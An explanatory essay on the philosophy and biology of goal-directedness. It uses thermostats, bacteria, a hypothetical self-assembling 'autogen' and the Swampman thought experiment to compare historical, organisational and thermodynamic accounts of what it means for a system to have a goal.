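# How to Tell Goal-Directed Behaviour from Mere Dynamics

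## What separates a goal from a process that merely ends somewhere

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that happens for the sake of some outcome. A dog paws at a door to get out, and a person boils water to make tea. Philosophers call explanations of this kind teleological, and scientists use them well beyond dogs and people. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, gives the example of bees that huddle together to keep warm. Few people now would say that a dropped stone falls in order to reach the ground, although it gets there at least as dependably as the dog gets out. The difference is surprisingly hard to state.

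Four cases illustrate the problem. A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom, and it does the same again if pushed. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. A bacterium in water near dissolving sugar moves towards higher concentrations and so ends up at the sugar. In the fourth case, which is imaginary, loose molecules come together by an extremely unlikely accident to form an atom-for-atom duplicate of that bacterium. The duplicate has no parents or evolutionary history, but it climbs the sugar gradient just as the original does.

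Most people would say that the bacterium has a goal and the ball does not. Opinion is divided on the thermostat. It is also divided on the duplicate, because some philosophers tie biological purpose to a history of natural selection, which the duplicate lacks.

### States, attractors and goals

A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. Given the bowl and gravity, the ball's state is its position and velocity. A photograph shows only the position, so a ball at rest at the bottom looks the same as one passing through at full speed. The thermostat's state includes the room temperature, the dial position and whether the heater is on.

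In physics, a system's microstate is its complete physical state, down to the position and motion of every particle. The duplicate has, by stipulation, the same microstate as the bacterium at the moment it forms. A macrostate is a coarser description that many microstates share, such as "the room is at 19 °C". The things people call goals are nearly always macrostates. A thermostat keeps the temperature steady without controlling individual molecules, and a bacterium can be "at the sugar" in countless ways.

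The dynamics of a system is the rule by which each state leads to the next. A change is mere dynamics if the present state and the laws describe it fully and an observer would gain nothing by mentioning a goal. Many systems also have an attractor, a state or set of states to which they return from many starting points. For a ball rolling in a bowl, the attractor is the bottom. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, describe an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave, and state as a general principle that any dynamic system eventually ends up in one. If that is right, having an attractor cannot be enough for having a goal, because every dynamic system would then have a goal.

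An outcome is a state or event that a process does or could bring about. A goal is an outcome for the sake of which a system behaves as it does. The question is what "for the sake of" requires.

A heated room shows how these terms come apart. Suppose that the air outside is at 5 °C, that the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, and that the heater, while on, adds 6 °C an hour. Write *T* for the room's temperature and *u* for the heater (1 when on, 0 when off). Then

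d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − 5) + 6*u*

where *k* measures how leaky the room is. With the windows shut, let *k* be 0.2 per hour. If the heater stays off, the room cools to 5 °C and remains there. That is an attractor, and nobody would call it the room's goal.

With a thermostat set to 20 °C, the room loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 °C an hour at that temperature, so the heater runs half the time and the temperature hovers around 20 °C. If someone opens a window slightly, raising *k* to 0.3, the loss becomes 4.5 °C an hour. The heater then runs three-quarters of the time, and the room stays around 20 °C. If they open the window wide, raising *k* to 0.5, the heater runs continuously and the room settles at 5 + 6/0.5 = 17 °C. The attractor and the outcome are now both 17 °C, but the thermostat's goal, if it has one, is still 20 °C.

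Philosophers call it goal failure when a process does not reach its goal. Tugby gives the example of a homing missile that a decoy leads astray. Its goal was still to destroy the target. Definitions that identify the goal with wherever the process goes have difficulty with such cases. *What does it mean to be an agent?*, for instance, describes goal-directed processes as those conducive to stable end states, and takes the end state to be the goal. That works only when the process reaches its goal. A goal also need not be a single end state. According to the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, it can be a range of acceptable states, such as a human body temperature of roughly 35 to 40 °C, or a gradient that ranks some states above others. "More sugar" would be a gradient goal, with no particular finishing point.

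The room reaches 5 °C by itself, but holding it at 20 °C takes a continuing supply of energy, which suggests one way to tell a goal from a mere end state. Busseniers and colleagues draw this distinction between a ball at rest in a pit, which is at a natural equilibrium, and bacteria and people, whose end states take active intervention to reach and keep. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, accordingly interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor.

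Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, draw a similar distinction but set stricter conditions. They call a process terminal if it runs until outside conditions allow no further change in that direction, as when magnets pull together or frozen food thaws. A target-directed process instead stops at a value fixed by something inside the system, and it requires work from a local source to change what would otherwise have happened. One of their examples shows that a supply of energy is not enough to make a process target-directed. Oil heated from below forms regular hexagonal convection cells, which persist far from equilibrium for as long as the heat flows. They still class the cells as terminal, because the pattern depends entirely on the heat gradient and the material. Defining goals as far-from-equilibrium attractors would count the cells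 as goal-directed unless the definition included a condition to exclude them.

### How a future outcome can matter now

A goal seems to lie ahead of the behaviour it explains, which is an old puzzle because physical science takes causes to come before their effects. An outcome that has not happened yet therefore cannot cause the behaviour, and it is hard to see how it could explain it either. Spinoza, whom Deacon and García-Valdecasas quote, complained that the doctrine of final causes turns nature upside down by taking causes for effects and effects for causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed backward causation among four reasons why teleology remains controversial in his field.

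Tugby replies that the worry misreads what such explanations claim. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case, there is no future cutting to influence the present, so describing the knife as "for cutting" must be true because of something the knife has now.

The usual solution generalises this by having something in the present stand in for the future outcome. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), identified it as the error, the difference between the present state and the final one. In negative feedback, that difference controls the behaviour, which in turn reduces it. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error is 3 °C, and it exists at the same time as the heater's response to it. *How Organisms Gained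 Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* defines a goal as a specific piece of information embodied in a system, such as a thermostat's set point. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, instead locate the source of guidance outside the system. On their view, the bacterium is guided by the chemical gradient that the food creates, which already surrounds the cell.

These proposals put the stand-in in different places, but each removes the paradox. That alone doesn't answer the main question, because every process has some present cause. The ball moves because of gravity and the slope beneath it, and the slope at each point leads down towards the bottom. An engineer could work out where the ball will rest from the shape of the bowl as easily as she could work out the temperature a room will settle at from the thermostat's dial. To separate the two cases, one would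 have to show that the dial setting stands for 20 °C in some sense in which the slope does not stand for the bottom.

A complete mechanical explanation of a system's behaviour does not rule out a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful and purposeless systems are equally deterministic wherever determinism applies. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* makes a similar point for biology by distinguishing weak teleology, where physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything the system does, from strong teleology, where only a goal could explain it. It places the strong kind outside biological explanation. If that is right, every biological candidate for a goal also has a mechanism, so finding the mechanism cannot count against the goal.

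### Whether, which and how well

Disputes about particular cases often mix up whether a system has a goal, which goal it has and how well it pursues it.

Skill is a poor guide to whether there is a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain they believed controlled feedback in movement. When such a patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The patient clearly has a purpose but performs badly, while the ball reaches the bottom almost every time. Some authors think that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Tugby considers the suggestion that the ball has a little of it. That view brings the question of whether something has a goal closer to the question of how well it performs, but the patient's case still shows that counting successes does not measure goal-directedness.

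It can be obvious that a system has a goal but unclear which goal it has. Tugby imagines his baby son crying at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby might have been crying for milk, play or a cuddle, but since he got none of them, the outcome doesn't show which. Tugby argues that if a theory defines goals by behaviour alone, there may be no fact about which one the baby had, which is a worse problem than not knowing. The thermostat beside the wide-open window raises the same problem, because a heater running nonstop in a room at 17 °C looks the same whether the dial is set to 18, 20 or 25. With the window shut, the three settings would lead to three different temperatures, which is one reason to experiment on a system instead of just watching it.

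Whether a system has a goal is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Rosenblueth and colleagues traced the concept of purpose to people's awareness of their own voluntary actions, but they also applied it to target-seeking torpedoes, which nobody thinks are aware of anything. Heylighen also holds that goal-directedness does not require conscious intention. Deacon and García-Valdecasas go furthest, calling a hypothetical self-repairing molecular system teleological even though they deny that it has any semblance of subjectivity. Their claim may be wrong, but arguing that the molecules feel nothing would not refute it. So finding that the bacterium has a goal would not settle whether it is conscious.

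### The order of the judgement

One can judge a particular case in a fixed order, starting with three decisions that need no experiment. These come first because the meaning of every later result depends on them.

1. Say what kind of goal the claim concerns. "The thermostat has a goal" might mean that it regulates a temperature, or that somebody built it for a purpose, or that a warm room is in some way good for the thermostat. Evidence for regulation is not evidence for the other two.
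2. Decide whether history may count. In the same surroundings the bacterium and its duplicate will behave alike from now on, or with the same probabilities if chance plays a part. No experiment on their behaviour can therefore show whether the missing ancestors matter.
3. Fix the system and the goal in advance. The system might be the thermostat alone or the thermostat with its heater and room. An observer who waits until the ball has stopped can always declare that the stopping place was the goal.
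4. Find the choice point, the moment at which the system could take more than one course. The bacterium can keep its heading or turn. The ball on its slope has no obvious alternative.
5. Disturb the system. Push the ball, open the window or carry the bacterium off to one side, and record whether it returns and by what route.
6. Change the outcome, so that the same behaviour no longer leads where it did, and see whether the behaviour changes too. If someone disconnects the heater in a cold room, the thermostat's switch simply stays closed.
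7. Score the result against a null model, meaning a description of the same system that does without goals. The goal has to earn its place by predicting something that the null model misses.
8. Run the comparison blind. A judge who knows that one record comes from a living cell and the other from a ball already has an opinion, so the judge should see the records without the labels.

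## What biologists mean when they say an organism has a goal

A biologist who says that a bacterium swims towards sugar in order to feed may be making a claim about the cell's ancestors, about what keeps it alive now, or about how its chemistry is organised. These claims need different evidence and lead to different conclusions about whether the thermostat and the duplicate bacterium have goals. Many biologists have tried to avoid choosing between them by using a more neutral word than "teleology".

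### Teleonomy and programmes

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" in 1958. Some of his colleagues had become so wary of teleology that they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Pittendrigh thought this caution was mistaken, because one can describe a system as end-directed without claiming that the end causes anything. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, considers this distinction between describing and explaining the valuable part of the proposal. People have to identify end-directed behaviour before they can explain it, and the description should survive if their explanation fails. Hennig also found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used the word in 1937 to describe what a person seems to be trying to do, without assuming an inner trait that causes it.

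Deacon and García-Valdecasas reverse Pittendrigh's point when they give the cautious sentence about the turtle as an example of teleonomic description. But their broader complaint, that a new name for end-directedness neither explains it nor explains it away, is fair.

In 1961 Ernst Mayr restricted the word "teleonomic" to systems that run on a programme, and in 1974 he contrasted these with what he called teleomatic processes. A teleomatic process, as MacNeill (2006) summarises it in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, simply follows natural laws to its end state. A rock falls to the ground, and a red-hot iron bar cools to the temperature of its surroundings. A teleonomic process reaches its end because a programme directs it, as when a fertilised egg develops into an adult or a beaver builds a dam. Mayr required a programme to be something material and to exist before the process starts (quoted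 in *Foundational issues of network models in biology*).

According to Hulswit's *Teleology* (1996), Charles Peirce thought that even the spreading of a gas was teleological in a weak sense, because the gas tends towards the same end state however its molecules are first arranged. He suggested the word "finious" for anyone who found "teleological" too strong.

Mayr's two conditions exclude less than they seem to. The bowl meets both, since it is material and exists before the ball starts rolling. A programme is supposed to differ from the bowl because it contains coded information, so the distinction depends on what counts as coded information, which is the same problem we met with the dial and the slope. The thermostat's setting could reasonably be called an instruction, and Mayr would probably not have objected. He held, in a passage reproduced in the *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993),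 that an organism acting on its genetic code is neither more nor less purposive than a programmed computer.

For organisms, it is hard to say whether a suitable programme exists. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) gives the example of a hare fleeing a fox. The hare's genes help to build its nervous system and may make it cautious, but they hardly settle whether it darts left or right. Mayr's partial answer was that a programme can leave room for learning and feedback. But the more it leaves open, the less it explains the particular thing the hare is trying to do. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy* (a different paper from Hennig's), conclude that the appeal to genetic programmes no longer seems to work. They also show that biologists never agreed on what "teleonomy" means. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod for the basic project of every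 living thing, which he took to be reproduction. Defining it as apparent purposiveness that results from an evolved programme or structure, without foresight, covers most uses.

### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

Functions belong to a system's parts and traits, while goals belong to the whole system. For example, a heart has the function of pumping blood, and the animal has the goal of finding food or escaping a predator. Two of the main accounts of biological purpose began as theories of function, so they need a further step before they apply to goals.

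A trait can have a function without giving the organism a corresponding goal. The pigment in human skin has the function of blocking ultraviolet light, but having the pigment doesn't give anyone the goal of avoiding the sun. The philosopher James DiFrisco, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, suggests that organisms have evolved to achieve certain things by various means, and that the goal of a behaviour is whatever aspect of fitness it serves. On this view, the function of the bacterium's sensor is to detect sugar, and the goal of its swimming is to get food.

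### Selected effects

The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that saying what something is for explains why it is there. In Dresow and Love's formulation of his schema, some *X* exists because it does *Z*. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander turned this into a claim about evolutionary history, arguing that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

Ancestral bacteria with a sensor that steered them towards sugar fed better and left more descendants than those without it. If they left 10 per cent more in each generation, and the two kinds started out equally common, then after 100 generations cells with the sensor would outnumber the rest by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000 to 1. Today's bacteria have the sensor because earlier sensors led earlier bacteria to sugar. An effect of the sensor therefore helps to explain why the sensor exists, but that effect occurred in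 the past, so the explanation does not require a cause to come after its effect.

This account explains failure well. If a mutation breaks a sensor, the sensor is still for detecting sugar, because that is what its working predecessors did. Similarly, a bacterium is making a mistake if it follows a useless chemical that happens to trigger its sensor.

The thermostat has no ancestors in the relevant sense. Wright's schema still fits it, since somebody put it on the wall because of what it does, but its purpose comes from that person's choice. Guy Cellerier, one of the writers Hennig discusses, similarly applied "teleonomic" to technology because its makers are products of evolution. Neither choice nor selection accounts for the chance duplicate's parts, so they have no functions, which many people find hard to accept.

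Deacon and García-Valdecasas raise a different objection, about how selection gets started. Following John Maynard Smith, they point out that selection requires organisms to multiply, producing more copies than can survive. To make a copy, a cell has to take in energy, build components and divide, and this work already seems to be directed towards an end. If it is, selection cannot be the source of all end-directedness, because some had to exist before selection could begin.

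A defender can answer that the earliest copying was ordinary chemistry, as purposeless as crystal growth, and that functions appeared only once selection had favoured some copiers for their effects. This answer is consistent and doesn't change the account of the bacterium's sensor, but the defender must then accept that the first self-copying systems, however elaborately organised, had no functions or goals.

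Someone who adopts this account needs evidence about the past. Watching a single bacterium swim shows what its sensor does now, but not whether selection favoured the sensor for doing that.

### Keeping oneself in being

Organisational theorists look to the present instead. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed an influential version of this approach in 2009, and Barandiaran and Rama extend it to behaviour in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. Organisational theorists start from the idea that an organism uses energy to rebuild the parts that allow it to obtain energy. The heart supplies the liver, lungs and blood vessels with blood, and they keep the heart alive. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on it. The state of the rest of the body also determines how well each part is doing at any moment. For example, someone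 who has hardly breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has been breathing normally.

The most general goal of an organism is then to keep itself in existence. The bacterium has this goal, and so does its duplicate, which maintains itself just as well. The thermostat does not, because warming the room doesn't repair its switch or replace its wiring. Barandiaran and Rama allow that such devices may be goal-directed in the limited sense of heading for an end that a designer or user has set, but don't consider them genuinely teleological.

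The organisational account differs from the selected-effects account on new traits. Suppose a mutation lets one bacterium detect a sugar that its ancestors couldn't, and the cell survives on that sugar. On the organisational account, the altered sensor already has the function of finding the sugar, whereas on the selected-effects account it acquires that function only after selection has favoured the mutant's descendants for having the sensor.

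The organisational account may count too many things as having goals. A candle flame, for example, also keeps itself going, because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and Rama answer that organisms also produce their own components and separate themselves from their surroundings, for instance with a membrane. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this distinction.

I find no such easy answer to another problem, which is that organisms pursue many ends that do nothing for their survival.

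Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass and tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café to get it, although tap water would have kept the guest alive. To explain such goals, they argue that behaviour forms a second self-maintaining system on top of metabolism. Each habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it, and habits come to depend on one another. A goal can help to maintain this web of habits without doing anything for the body, which would explain the guest's search. But almost anything a person does persistently could count as maintaining some habit, which makes it harder to say what behaviour without a goal would look like.

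Barandiaran and Rama reduce this risk by setting conditions on how goal-directed behaviour begins, proceeds and ends. If someone out walking finds a 50-euro note, bending down to pick it up is goal-directed, but the walk was not aimed at finding it. During the behaviour, the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another means. Success should then lead to something else, and failure to an adjustment, a new method or giving up. A washing machine that repeats the same cycle does none of these things.

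Like other critics of equating goals with attractors, they want to allow for a system failing to reach its goal. They add that equating the two would make death the main goal of every living thing. They think of a goal as a temporary attractor, which shapes behaviour until the system satisfies or abandons it and another replaces it.

Barandiaran and Rama apply all this to an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants aged 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant wants the toy, but that the habit of reaching for A has overridden the memory of seeing it go to B. An observer who inferred the goal from the end point would instead conclude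 that the infant wanted to reach A. The infants' behaviour after the error gives Barandiaran and Rama some support. In one study they cite, infants looked more at other people immediately after a failed search, as if something had gone wrong. Experimenters also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants go on to try B, though the two found little published evidence of this.

It is unclear how far these conditions apply to the bacterium. The bacterium maintains itself, but it has no nervous system and so lacks that kind of web of habits.

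### The autogen

Deacon and García-Valdecasas also think that purpose depends on a system's present organisation, but they want to find the simplest physical system that could have a purpose. Even a bacterium is too complicated for that, so they describe a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, which resembles a virus but can repair and copy itself without a host cell. It consists of two processes, each of which would run down on its own.

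One process is reciprocal catalysis, in which two kinds of molecule each speed up the production of the other. Write *A* and *B* for these catalysts and *S* for a side product. A simple version is

raw materials → *B* (sped up by *A*)

raw materials → *A* + *S* (sped up by *B*)

More *A* leads to more *B*, which leads to more *A*, so the reaction accelerates. It dies down as the raw materials run short and the catalysts drift too far apart to meet.

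The other process is self-assembly, in which the *S* molecules fit together into a shell, roughly as molecules join a growing crystal. Each molecule that joins leaves fewer in the surrounding liquid, so growth slows and may stop before the shell closes.

Catalysis produces *S*, which replaces the molecules that the growing shell uses up and so keeps self-assembly from stalling. Shells therefore grow best where catalysis is fastest, and they tend to close around the catalysts. A closed shell keeps *A* and *B* together and cuts them off from the raw materials outside, so catalysis stops before it uses them up.

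Nothing more happens until something breaks the shell. If raw materials are then available, catalysis restarts and continues until a new shell closes. Sometimes it may produce enough molecules for more than one shell, so that one autogen becomes two. Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that such systems could pass on variations and evolve. They present the autogen as a system that could exist, built from kinds of process common in living things, not as one that anyone has made.

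They call the closed shell a target state because neither process would end there on its own and the combined system returns to it after damage. The bacterium would have a goal for the same reason, with vastly more processes constraining one another. The thermostat does work against the room's spontaneous cooling, and they accept that its behaviour is directed towards the set point. But it produces neither the set point nor the conditions that keep it working, so on their criteria it has no purpose of its own.

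Babcock and McShea locate the source of guidance outside the system and deny that anything is teleological from within. Deacon and García-Valdecasas reply that each process in the autogen does depend on conditions outside itself, but the other process creates those conditions, so they lie inside the autogen as a whole. The combined reaction also builds the shell that stops it, and it stops with material still left to react. In these ways it differs from the ball that stops at the bottom of the bowl, although one could object that the closed shell is likewise just where the reaction stops.

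They also call the autogen teleological, not merely teleonomic, because, they argue, its target state has value for the system itself. This claim is harder to defend, since a chemist who denied that the closed shell had value for the system would make the same predictions about the molecules.

### The dispute over agency

Many of these disagreements have come up again in an argument about whether organisms are agents, meaning roughly that they act for reasons or goals of their own. In 2025 DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". According to Quanta Magazine, they argue that the term refers either to something biologists already study or to a mysterious power that no mechanism could explain, like the vital force of eighteenth-century biology. They also think the concept leads to circular explanations. If agency is the capacity to act in ways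 that promote one's goals, then saying an organism did so because of its agency adds nothing.

The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that critics have misunderstood the proposal. In 2022 she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence and functioning by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. This definition requires no conscious desire and no departure from physics, and Sultan considers the claim that agency is widespread a testable hypothesis. The definition is close to the organisational account of goals. It answers the charge of mysticism, but may not answer the charge of relabelling. The philosopher Samir Okasha says that agency often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond in different ways, which biologists have always recognised.

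Supporters also argue that behaviour can lead evolution. When animals take up a new food or move to a new habitat, they change the selective pressures on their descendants, and genetic change follows. DiFrisco need not deny this. He regards an organism's "decision" as shorthand for a mechanism that responds to context and conflicting signals. To strengthen their case, supporters would need to show that agency helps predict something that the mechanism and its plasticity don't. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who defends the idea, agrees that it first needs a proper theory, and Quanta Magazine acknowledges that none yet exists. For now, the critics seem to be right that using agency as an explanation isn't justified, although people can still describe an organism as having goals.

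In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (May 2026), Pierrick Bourrat and Andrew Barron take a position between the two sides. They accept weak teleology but not strong teleology, in which only a goal could explain what a system does. They base this on a distinction philosophers draw between weak emergence, where higher-level phenomena reduce in principle to lower-level ones, and strong emergence, where they don't. They think biologists have as little reason to accept strong teleology as strong emergence.

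They then ask which biological systems are candidates for having a goal. Their test is to imagine moving a system to a random new place in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself there and, where applicable, reproduce, it is a candidate.

| Moved at random | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene, within the nucleus | Generally fails to replicate without a suitable starting site nearby | No |
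| Autonomous retrotransposon (a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome), within the cell | Encodes the proteins it needs and can go on copying itself | Yes |
| Long motor neuron, within the body | Does not survive for long | No |
| Heart, within the body | Fails unless surgeons reconnect it | No |
| Bacterium, within its watery surroundings | Feeds and divides as before | Yes |
| Honeybee hive, to another site | Continues to grow and reproduce | Yes |

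Whether something passes the test depends on what counts as its normal environment. Some retrotransposons, for example, can't make the proteins they need and pass only in cells where others supply them. Bourrat and Barron admit they have no general rule for choosing the environment. Passing also shows only that something could have a goal, because they leave open whether having a goal requires representing it.

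They warn mainly against attributing a larger system's goal to one of its parts, which they call a metonymic fallacy. If something can maintain itself only in a particular position within a larger system, any goal belongs to the larger system. They apply this test only to living things, but it extends easily to the thermostat, which does nothing useful until someone wires it to a heater. The goal of a warm room, if anything has it, more plausibly belongs to the people who live there.

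Biologists can still say that the heart is for pumping blood. A full mechanical account of the heart would be very long, and Bourrat and Barron think that the short version is often enough. It can also suggest hypotheses to test. But a convenient description can hide a mistake about whose goal a behaviour serves. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, but later research found that the workers collectively control her.

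## Whether two physically identical systems can differ in having a goal

The chance duplicate of the bacterium has the same microstate as the original, yet under the selected-effects account only the original's sensor has a function. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1970s, usually with rabbits or people in place of bacteria. Much of the argument depends on what one wants the word "goal" to mean. Because the microstates are identical, no experiment on the two systems alone could show which one has the function.

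### The identical-state argument

Suppose the bacterium and its duplicate are in separate dishes that match particle for particle, and that everything nearby that could affect the dishes matches too. Let *x* be the complete microstate of either cell together with its surroundings.

1. Both cases start from the same *x*.
2. What happens next depends only on *x* and the laws of physics, which are the same for both.
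3. If the laws are deterministic, *x* leads to a single future, so the two cases have the same future. If the laws involve chance, *x* gives each possible future a probability, and the two cases have the same probabilities.
4. A test consists of doing something to a system and recording what follows. If an experimenter does the same thing to both cells, step 3 applies to whatever follows.
5. Hence no test from this moment on can separate the cells.

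So either both cells have the goal, or neither does, or they differ in something that no forward-looking test can reach.

If the laws involve chance, the two cells may still do different things. Suppose each has a 0.3 chance of turning in the next second. The chance that one turns and the other goes straight is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so an observer who watched a single pair might easily think the cells differed. But if she tested many fresh pairs, about 30 per cent of the originals and about 30 per cent of the duplicates would turn.

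Unlike an experimenter, a historian might be able to tell the original cell from the duplicate by the traces of its past, but only if those traces lie outside the region in which the two cases match. For example, the original may have a sister cell in another flask, while the duplicate has none. If the matching region includes every sister cell and laboratory notebook, no one could tell from present evidence which cell had ancestors.

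### When two systems share only a macrostate

No one will ever have two cells that match in every particle. Two real cells share at most a macrostate, and tests can often tell such cells apart.

Two rooms like the one described earlier lose heat to outside air at 5 °C. The first has a working thermostat set to 20 °C. In the second, the heater has jammed at half power, so it adds 3 °C an hour whatever the temperature. With the windows shut and *k* at 0.2 per hour, the second room settles at 5 + 3/0.2 = 20 °C. Both rooms are now at 20 °C, and their heaters give out the same heat on average.

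If we now open both windows slightly, raising *k* to 0.3, the thermostat keeps its heater on for longer and the first room stays at about 20 °C. The second room cools towards 5 + 3/0.3 = 15 °C and is at about 17.7 °C after two hours. Although the rooms started at the same temperature, their microstates differed because only one had a working switch, and opening the windows revealed this difference.

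So the identical-state argument gives no reason to stop experimenting, but it does limit what the results can support. Experiments can show how two systems differ now, but not whether a difference in the past alone would affect whether a system has a goal.

### Goals fixed by the present state

The simplest response is that a system's present state and the laws of nature determine whether it has a goal, so the bacterium and its duplicate either both have a goal or both lack one. The organisational account is a version of this response, because the two cells maintain themselves equally well.

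One argument for this response is that science looks for causes, so it should classify things by their causal powers, and a duplicate organ has exactly the causal powers of the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes this argument but objects that many real kidneys, such as those of people on dialysis, would then not count as kidneys, because they can no longer do what kidneys do. An organisational theorist can reply that the patient's body still needs something to clean its blood, and that this need is part of the body's present state even when the kidney can't meet it.

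Another worry is that a standard based only on present structure is too easy to meet. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on an online forum, points out that drifting gas will happen to spell "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe at some moment. The post distinguishes between being historically optimised, which means being shaped by some process such as natural selection, and being structurally optimised, which means having a structure that fits a purpose well, whatever its origin. If structure is enough for meaning, the gas seems to mean something. A reply beneath the post suggests that it doesn't, because nothing in the gas produces or uses the pattern, whereas a human formed by accident would have all the machinery to do both.

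The same reply works for goals. The duplicate bacterium would turn towards sugar on its left or its right, and would turn again if someone moved the sugar. The gas disperses almost at once and responds to nothing. A theory based on present structure can therefore exclude the gas by requiring a capacity to respond.

### Goals fixed by history

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant it as a counterexample to Larry Wright's historical theory of functions. The rabbits have no history of selection, but Boorse thought we could still say what their parts were for.

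In Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica goes to live in Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and appears to write philosophy papers, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless thought that the replica couldn't recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone before, and that it had no thoughts.

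Ruth Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. She based this mainly on the double's lack of ancestors, while Davidson based his conclusion on what Swampman had never learned. Only the lack of ancestors matters much for the bacterium.

Many people find it obvious that Swampman would want things. If he is thirsty and reaches for a glass, it is hard to believe that he isn't trying to drink. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014, online copy of a 1996 paper) defends the historical view by asking why things belong together in a science. She defines a real kind as a group whose members support reliable generalisations for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of genes from shared ancestors and selection keeps removing harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman also form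 a real kind, but the reason is that they have the same inner constitution.

Neither reason connects Swampman to anyone else. Millikan accepts that if humans generally salivate, Davidson probably does, and that if Davidson does, Swampman probably does too. She also accepts that we can therefore infer something about Swampman from humans in general. But she argues that this connection is only logical, and lacks the kind of causal link that would make Swampman part of what human psychology studies.

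This is a good reason to leave Swampman out of the human species, but it doesn't settle whether he has goals. Real kinds also include substances like gold, whose samples resemble one another because of what they are made of now. The dispute is over whether goals are more like species or more like gold.

Millikan also argues that without a history, nothing in Swampman is supposed to do anything, so nothing in him can go wrong. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then on her view that is as much its function as thinking is. Organisational theorists will disagree, because thinking helps keep Swampman alive and being made into soup does not.

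Karen Neander's replies aim to weaken the intuition. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that anything in nature so intricately organised as if for a purpose has come from a design process, in which she includes selection. People have learned to infer functions from the appearance of design, she argues, and they keep doing so in imaginary cases where the inference fails. Fred Dretske made a similar point by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. He thought there was no basis for calling the gauge broken, though it is tempting to do so, because nobody had designed it to measure fuel.

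Neander and Millikan also compare their theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition wouldn't be water, whatever people called it. Similarly, Swampman might only seem to have beliefs and goals. Papineau takes this argument furthest, and denies in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that the case counts against the theory at all.

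The comparison with water is a fair answer to someone who relies on intuition alone. But chemists had independent evidence about what water is made of, and defenders of the historical theory need similar evidence. They look for it in how well the theory accounts for the thoughts and functions of real organisms.

People are a harder case than bacteria for theories that make goals depend on history. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman feels the same thirst Davidson would have felt. The encyclopedia gives the example of a sensation of red, which Swampman can hardly have without seeming to see something red. It is equally hard to see how he could feel thirsty without wanting a drink. Dretske avoided this conclusion by making experience depend on history as well.

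The duplicate bacterium's sensor, like the mutant's new one, would have no function at first. Its descendants' sensors would gain one once selection had favoured them, even if they were built exactly like the first. A defender can accept this odd consequence, but it means that the new function makes no difference to how the sensor behaves.

### Surroundings and observers

Two cells can also match inside while their surroundings differ. One bacterium might be near dissolving sugar and its exact copy near a useless chemical that triggers the same sensor. Both swim up their gradients, but only the first gets food. On Babcock and McShea's view, which locates guidance outside the organism, the two cells have different guides. This is consistent with the identical-state argument, which applies only when the surroundings match as well. Because the difference is in the surroundings, an experimenter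 can investigate it, for instance by exchanging the two chemicals.

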